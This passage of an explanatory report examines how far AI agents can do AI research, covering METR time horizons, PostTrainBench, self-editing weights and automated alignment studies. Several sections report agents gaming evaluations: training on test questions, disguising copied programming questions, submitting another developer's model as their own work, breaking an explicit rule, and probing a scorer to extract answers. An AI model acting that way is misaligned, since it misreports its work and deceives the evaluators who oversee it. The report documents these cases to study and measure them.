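| Sakana AI | RSI technology | Presents itself as an early developer | Varies by project | Experimental systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine |

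## Can agents do model-building work when the goal is set for them?

When a person has chosen the problem, as with OpenAI's intern, the agent still has to carry out the work. Agents can already do this on small models with a clear score to raise, sometimes faster than skilled people. There is much less public evidence that they can do it on large models, and agents have gained some of their scores by cheating.

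### Why long tasks are hard

A model-building task can take an agent hundreds of steps, such as reading a file, editing a script or checking a log. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and a single error ruins the result. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, the agent has to make errors about a tenth as often.

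Agents can partly overcome this problem by fixing their errors. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors in time does about as well as one that errs on 0.1%. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a run that depended on such fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one chip to teach a small Google model to write code. It began training on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. Its next evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing, so it downloaded the file. Over 104 turns, which cost $4.62 in model use, the agent raised the small model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%.

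An agent can also recover from a bad result that produces no error message. In a case from *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a small model to answer graduate-level science questions. The first version loaded and produced text, but it had learned to copy the instructions instead of answering and scored zero on 20 sample questions. The agent changed the format of the training data, and a later version scored 30.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the agent had fixed a formatting fault but taught the model little science.

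Mistakes waste more time and computing power on a cluster. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) compares experiments on a model of about 124 million parameters (weights) with its own on a model of 30 billion. The small runs take minutes, so an agent can repeat each one until random variation averages out. The large runs take weeks on many chips, and so does every repeat. During the large runs, the agent also has to manage storage, checkpoints and machine failures.

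Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. This is a single case that the company picked, but real training runs depend on this kind of work.

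### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

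P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the formula gives one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. When an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also isn't 50% on every such task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, as in the *pⁿ* calculation, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5 evidently failed some tasks because it lacked the necessary abilities,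 and making fewer slips would not have fixed that.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time for task length has shortened from about seven months to about four. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

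To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Its suite has few such tasks for the strongest models, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the analyst's choices. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices, in a post excerpted in PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*. When it corrected one modelling mistake in March 2026, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

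One of these choices is how to score cheating. METR searches its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them. Counting a hacked run as a success rather than a failure raises the horizon, and on the longest tasks a few such decisions can change the estimate a lot. METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is scored, and METR does not consider the figures robust.

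Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when he counted people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

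In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of the time horizon mean equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. As a result, METR's curve overstates early improvement relative to later improvement.

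METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

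METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as freelance contractors. An engineer who knows the lab's code would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so a horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that an agent can replace that engineer for two days.

### Making training code faster

METR's tasks cover much more than model-building. Anthropic runs a narrower test on every model it releases. It gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

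In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of the work.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have spent years tuning the software behind frontier models, so an agent will find far less waste there. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The human figure is less useful at the top of the range, because Claude gets well beyond what a person does in a working day and the figure doesn't show what a good engineer could reach in a month.

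### Training a small model

Faster code barely changes the trained model. Other tests ask an agent to improve the model itself, or to do the research that this requires. Several of the older ones are now mainly of historical interest. RE-Bench, which compares agents with people on open-ended machine-learning research tasks, is now part of METR's horizon suite. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. By March 2026, a system had reached medal level in up to 47% of them, according to Rank and colleagues. PaperBench asks agents to replicate published research papers. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which the agent reproduces a paper's results using its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

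Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench is closer to a lab's own work. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but no training data or starter code. The benchmark pairs four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, for 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the original model's score.

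The table shows average results across the four small models, in per cent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and introduces the system in the next column. The last column shows scores for the versions that the small models' own developers post-trained and released. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which those developers' post-training raised scores least.

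| Test | Before training | Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (November 2026) | TrainExplorer (November 2026) | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
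| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of it and TrainExplorer closed 72%.

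The March result was less impressive than it looks. The untrained models often gave the right answer in the wrong format. They scored 18.1% without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions, and thought approaching 50% would take harder methods. The November scores go beyond the gains they expected to come easily, but remain far behind in creative writing and competition maths.

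Agents already beat the developers at tool calling, but they have an unfair advantage there because they could train a separate specialist for each test, while the developers released one general-purpose version of each model. On the other hand, the agents had ten hours on one chip, and official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. The result shows that an agent can tune a small model for one narrow skill with very little compute, but not that it could produce the general-purpose version.

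The agents' methods were also conservative. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, and only on some tasks. Agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script without trying a different approach. Many stopped hours before their time ran out.

TrainExplorer tries to correct these habits. Before training starts, one agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers for candidate methods. The system then changes one component at a time to identify which change helped. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% with an ordinary coding harness and 39.0% with TrainExplorer. It switched strategy 9.5% of the time with the ordinary harness and 37.5% of the time with TrainExplorer. *AutoTrainess* (2026) takes a similar approach, with reusable instructions, based on human experience,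 for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%.

People got these large gains from the same models by writing down how a careful researcher works. In such systems, people supply part of the method as well as the goal.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

Shi and colleagues at Amazon tested a research loop, A-Evolve-Training, on a model about eight times as large as the biggest in PostTrainBench. The system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition, run by Nvidia, in which models solve logic puzzles. People built and checked the starting code, the data pipeline and the evaluation. The system then ran for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention.

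In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-built baseline. One reran it to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training. Another agent then read their reports and rewrote the search plan for the next round. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialists that passed work to each other, but errors built up as each agent worked from another's unfinished results.

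The agents raised the model's score on the public leaderboard from the human-built baseline of 0.80 to 0.86. The top human entry had 0.87, and the system placed eighth of roughly 4,000 entries as of 1 June 2026. Live Science calls the improvement modest. Peter Bentley, the professor who wants self-improving systems to enhance their own hardware, told the publication that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself was "nonsense". The experiment shows that agents can run a multi-week training project and come close to the best human entrants, but it doesn't refute Bentley, because it didn't improve the research agents themselves.

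Shi and colleagues put more weight on what happened in the third round. The agents had raised the system's internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly through one type of puzzle, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The system concluded that the internal score had become misleading. In the fourth round, it looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, and it gained another point.

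Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But they had already given the planning agent fixed rules that ranked the leaderboard above the internal score and treated a gap between the two as a warning sign. The agent applied these rules well, which is useful, but it didn't come up with them. The researchers also ran the whole campaign only once, and a one-point gain could be luck.

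The same system has since post-trained Nemotron models of 120 and 550 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues claim only that the loop runs at that size, because they have no human result for comparison.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these tests, agents improve a model by training it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead let Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, edit its own weights directly by writing code. The software blocked every form of training. The model could run up to 200 pieces of code, test itself up to 20 times, and compare its answers to the same maths problems before and after an edit.

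The model's main weakness was that many of its answers never ended. It often reached the right result and then repeated a sentence until it ran out of space. In one session, the model compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that didn't. This gave it a direction, *u*, that separated the two kinds. It then slightly weakened that direction in two of its weight matrices:

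*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

On 490 problems the model had not seen, this edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions, in which their software checked each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised one type of setting by the same amount in every layer that has it. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. Another edit gained 4.0 points. The third gained 0.5, which was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom.

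All eight sessions started from the original weights, so Fan and colleagues' description of a model that keeps getting better is misleading. The 6.6-point gain is the best result from eight separate attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't meet definitions of recursive self-improvement that require a system to use its revised version in the next round.

The edits also seem to have taught the model to stop generating text, but there is no sign that they taught it more mathematics. A related experiment at MIT suggests the same. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, largely by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. Astra failed to improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. Large gains may be possible only when a simple fault hides what a model can already do.

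In another task, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the model with noise until the copy could solve nothing, then told the original model only that some values were corrupted. The original model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy reached 33.0% accuracy, against 58.5% for the undamaged version. It would have reached 55.0% if the model had changed only the damaged matrix.

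Smaller models in the same family did far worse. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions added random noise to their own weights, which broke the models. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though four models from one family are limited evidence for that. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve any new version that a model makes of itself.

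### Scale, unclear goals and cheating

Even the 30-billion-parameter model in Shi and colleagues' comparison with human entrants is small by frontier standards. These experiments also start from an already pretrained model, so they don't test whether an agent could manage the months-long run that produces a frontier model. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which agents had to speed up the pretraining of a model about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speedup that people had achieved. Models have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason for caution about Anthropic's 52x figure.

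All of these model-improving tests also give the agent a score to raise. A lab's staff often have to work out what "better" means before they can measure it, and agents do worse when success is less clear. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored tests favour well-defined tasks and so overstate how well agents handle the messier work inside a lab. This objection applies more to how capable agents are than to how fast they improve on a fixed test. PostTrainBench scores rose quickly under unchanged rules, though the gains may not extend to other work.

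Scores can also rise without any improvement in the model. Rank and colleagues' checker flagged five agents for training models on test material, in 23 cases altogether. One agent loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming questions into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

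Agents did some of this despite clear instructions. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. Four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the model. If so, the length of the task caused the violation, and a safety instruction could be lost in the same way during a long research project.

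Rank and colleagues worry that more capable agents cheat more. Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in their tests and also the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so the pattern doesn't always hold. Their checker can also miss cases, especially when an agent hides its copying well. When an agent's training run produces a high test score, a lab therefore still needs a person or another system to inspect the training data and try the model on questions the agent could not have found.

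## Can agents decide what to research?

A system that builds its successor alone would have to choose its own goals as well as reach them. Researchers call the ability to choose goals well "research judgement" or "research taste". Anthropic describes it as knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. So far, agents do well at this mainly when they can quickly get a score that shows whether an idea has worked.

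### Why judgement matters

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. A new employee gets an instruction, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out the method when a person supplies the goal. It says Claude is weak at choosing goals, and that this weakness is the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

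An agent that can run any experiment but can't judge which proposals should get a lab's chips needs a person to choose each new assignment, so it remains an assistant however fast it works. Judgement also matters during a project, because when an experiment disappoints, someone has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small to show anything.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. High-level planning took up relatively little of their time, but a project's productivity depended on it. They expected planning and the analysis of results to be harder to automate than writing or debugging code. Agents have improved greatly since then. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities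 and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on records of its researchers' work from January to March 2026. The researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 points at which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

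Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because there were only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The models have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much.

Tom's Hardware objects that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Anthropic agrees that the comparison isn't like-for-like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude.

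Whether the model or the researchers would choose better over a whole project depends on how often the researchers go wrong. Suppose every decision is either a detour, where the model wins 64% of the time, or a strong choice, where it wins 20%. The model would then win most decisions only if detours made up more than 68% of them. Many real decisions fall in between, and Anthropic gives no figure for those. But a model can give a useful second opinion well before it becomes a better researcher than the person using it, provided that person can tell when to listen to it.

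Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate what they would have led to. The researchers had already chosen the problems, so the study measures how well a model can steer an investigation but provides little evidence of whether it could choose which one to start.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the AI safety project mentioned earlier, Anthropic's agents ran the whole investigation. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The problem resembles one that people may face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher labelled which of two chatbot responses was better, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels. The measure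 of success was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's performance, *s* is the student's performance after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the student's performance when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels.

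Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use.

Some of the agents' ideas surprised the researchers. The student represents similar examples in similar ways internally, so one method, "overlap density", checked, among other things, whether the teacher had given the same label to examples with similar representations. It then trained the student on the more consistent half of the data and reached a PGR of 0.75. Agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

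People still made some important choices. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that they picked this problem because it has a single objective score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions made things worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed workflow, the agents rushed into full experiments before trying their ideas in smaller tests.

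The agents' best method carried over well to maths problems, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well to programming, with 0.47. The second-best worked on maths but made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method apparently was never tested on the production system. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the larger model. They also found that agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data at hand.

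Some agents also exploited the scoring system. They changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on them.

### Ten failures of alignment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

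Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction *c* of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest ones. The evaluation also ruled out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The gains held up on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

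For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. A method scores zero if any one benchmark doesn't improve, and a researcher who had seen the first results might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but it does show that agents can beat experts when only the agents can test their ideas against a score.

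In another experiment, which bears more directly on judgement, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although varied starting points had helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong project.

The later agents ran on a newer model and started with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. In a test on sycophancy, removing this survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents also stuck closely to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on published work. They may not have needed a researcher to suggest a direction because earlier researchers had already published a good one.

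Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to an AI system building its successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to write training data that would reduce all ten faults. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only these ten faults. Still, once people had specified the faults, the weaker model came close to Anthropic's own result on the stronger model.

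### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems with no score to improve. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

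They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The question in the first was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The second called for a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and as much computing power as the authors thought necessary.

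The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

On the personality question, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours using three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. It then trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. One of the original authors, David Africa, called this "weak and potentially circular".

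On the detector question, the agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then concluded that no signal inside the model could do what the question required. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't support such a general claim.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

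To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it made most of the same mistakes. It spent its whole model budget in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

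Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the question their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published the full reviews. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. But a more sympathetic reviewer would still have found a sweeping conclusion based on six quick failures.

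Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The engineering was more surprising, because most of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### Why the results differ

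| Study | Who chose the problem | Score available to the agents | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next steps (Anthropic) | Anthropic's researchers | None | A Claude model that knew how the session ended | Models preferred 64% of the time after human detours, about 20% after strong human choices |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Wen and colleagues | PGR, with unlimited submissions | Automatic test | 0.97 for agents, 0.23 for two people |
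| Ten alignment failures (Chen and colleagues) | Chen and colleagues | Three to five benchmarks for each failure | Benchmarks and automated audits | Agents' best method beat untested human ideas on all seven failures compared |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | Authors of the original papers | None, only written reviews by AI | The original authors | Both papers rejected |

The last two studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a score. An agent can tell from a score when an approach is failing and whether the latest change helped, which otherwise takes judgement. The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of feedback too, but a review that rejects a paper doesn't show which new direction would lead to a better one. They would have had to spend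 hours or days on each direction to find out, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour of training.

The choice of judge also matters, because experts in the subject can catch a poor choice of data or an overly broad conclusion that a benchmark can't detect. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors warn that on vaguely defined tasks, automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that both agents and people miss. A lab could then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. The risk is greater when one model judges another, as in Anthropic's next-step study, because both may miss the same errors.

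People chose the problem in all four studies, so none of the studies tests whether agents can decide what is worth working on, which is the most senior kind of judgement on Anthropic's career ladder.

### Is judgement needed if most progress is incremental?

Anthropic answers doubts about Claude's judgement mainly by arguing that most AI progress is incremental and depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. The company also suggests that producing many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Willison quotes an explanation of compute multipliers that contains a stronger prediction, that Claude will be able to discover them "entirely by itself".

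An agent can make up for poor judgement by testing enough ideas. If each idea independently has a chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An agent whose ideas work 2% of the time has a 95% chance of finding a good one in 150 tries, but only a 10% chance in five. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time has a 67% chance in five tries. Poor judgement therefore matters much less when experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers than when the budget covers only a few.

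Chen and colleagues' experiments were cheap, but a full-size training run takes months. Labs therefore test ideas on small models first, and someone has to judge which gains will survive at full size. The weak-to-strong method, for example, looked promising but did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues expect a related problem in alignment, where some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so agents would get far fewer attempts at fixing them.

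Anthropic makes a stronger case for faster research than for a system that works alone. If agents do most of the work, each researcher can direct far more of it, even if Claude never develops good research taste. Agents can already greatly improve training code when people set the goal. But people still choose the direction, and the argument doesn't explain how a system could manage without them. According to Tom's Hardware, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's account a "bait and switch", arguing that the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

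Anthropic's second argument, which it relies on for full autonomy, is that models may acquire taste as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for this argument. Training could raise the figure further if someone found a reliable way to score judgement. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognised good research could be used to train agents to produce it. Their own AI reviewer rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

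John Thickstun objected in the Los Angeles Times that AI had brought only minor improvements. But independent gains multiply, so many small ones could still produce a much better model. To show that they won't, Thickstun would need evidence that small improvements run out unless someone has a new idea.

Peter Bentley points out in Live Science that computer systems have improved themselves for decades, for example through evolutionary computation, which varies programs and keeps the better ones. He thinks it is much harder for AI to do the research behind a more powerful successor. He also requires the system to improve its hardware, but this matters less for a single successor, because a lab can train its next model on chips it already owns. Unless Bentley can show that agents need better hardware to produce even one successor, his objection applies only to a long series of them.

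The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 all expected automation over the next five years to centre on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They have been right about the order so far, but even the optimists underestimated the speed. Two of the eight thought agents would be able to program and run experiments from a researcher's description within five years, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed the engineering in two years. Sceptics who think planning will hold agents back would need evidence that it still limits a lab's progress when experiments are easy to run. Planning makes up only a small share of agents' output at OpenAI, but that doesn't establish this, because staff may not be asking agents to plan.

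Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential for speeding up AI research. But their agents failed because they dismissed hypotheses after weak experiments and kept patching a paper that needed a fresh start, not because they lacked an idea on the scale of the Transformer. Incremental research requires the same decisions. When a lab scales something up and it breaks, researchers have to decide whether to fix it or drop it. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it gave agents and senior researchers the same proposals and computing budget, let each group choose what to pursue, and compared the results on a full-size model. None of these four studies made that comparison.

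## How much of the labs' own research work do agents do?

Agents can do much of a lab's work without choosing its direction. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell the agents they are measuring, have published internal records of how much work those agents do. Anthropic measures lines of code, successful sessions and the share of work automated to each level. OpenAI measures running time, spending and completed tasks.

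### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

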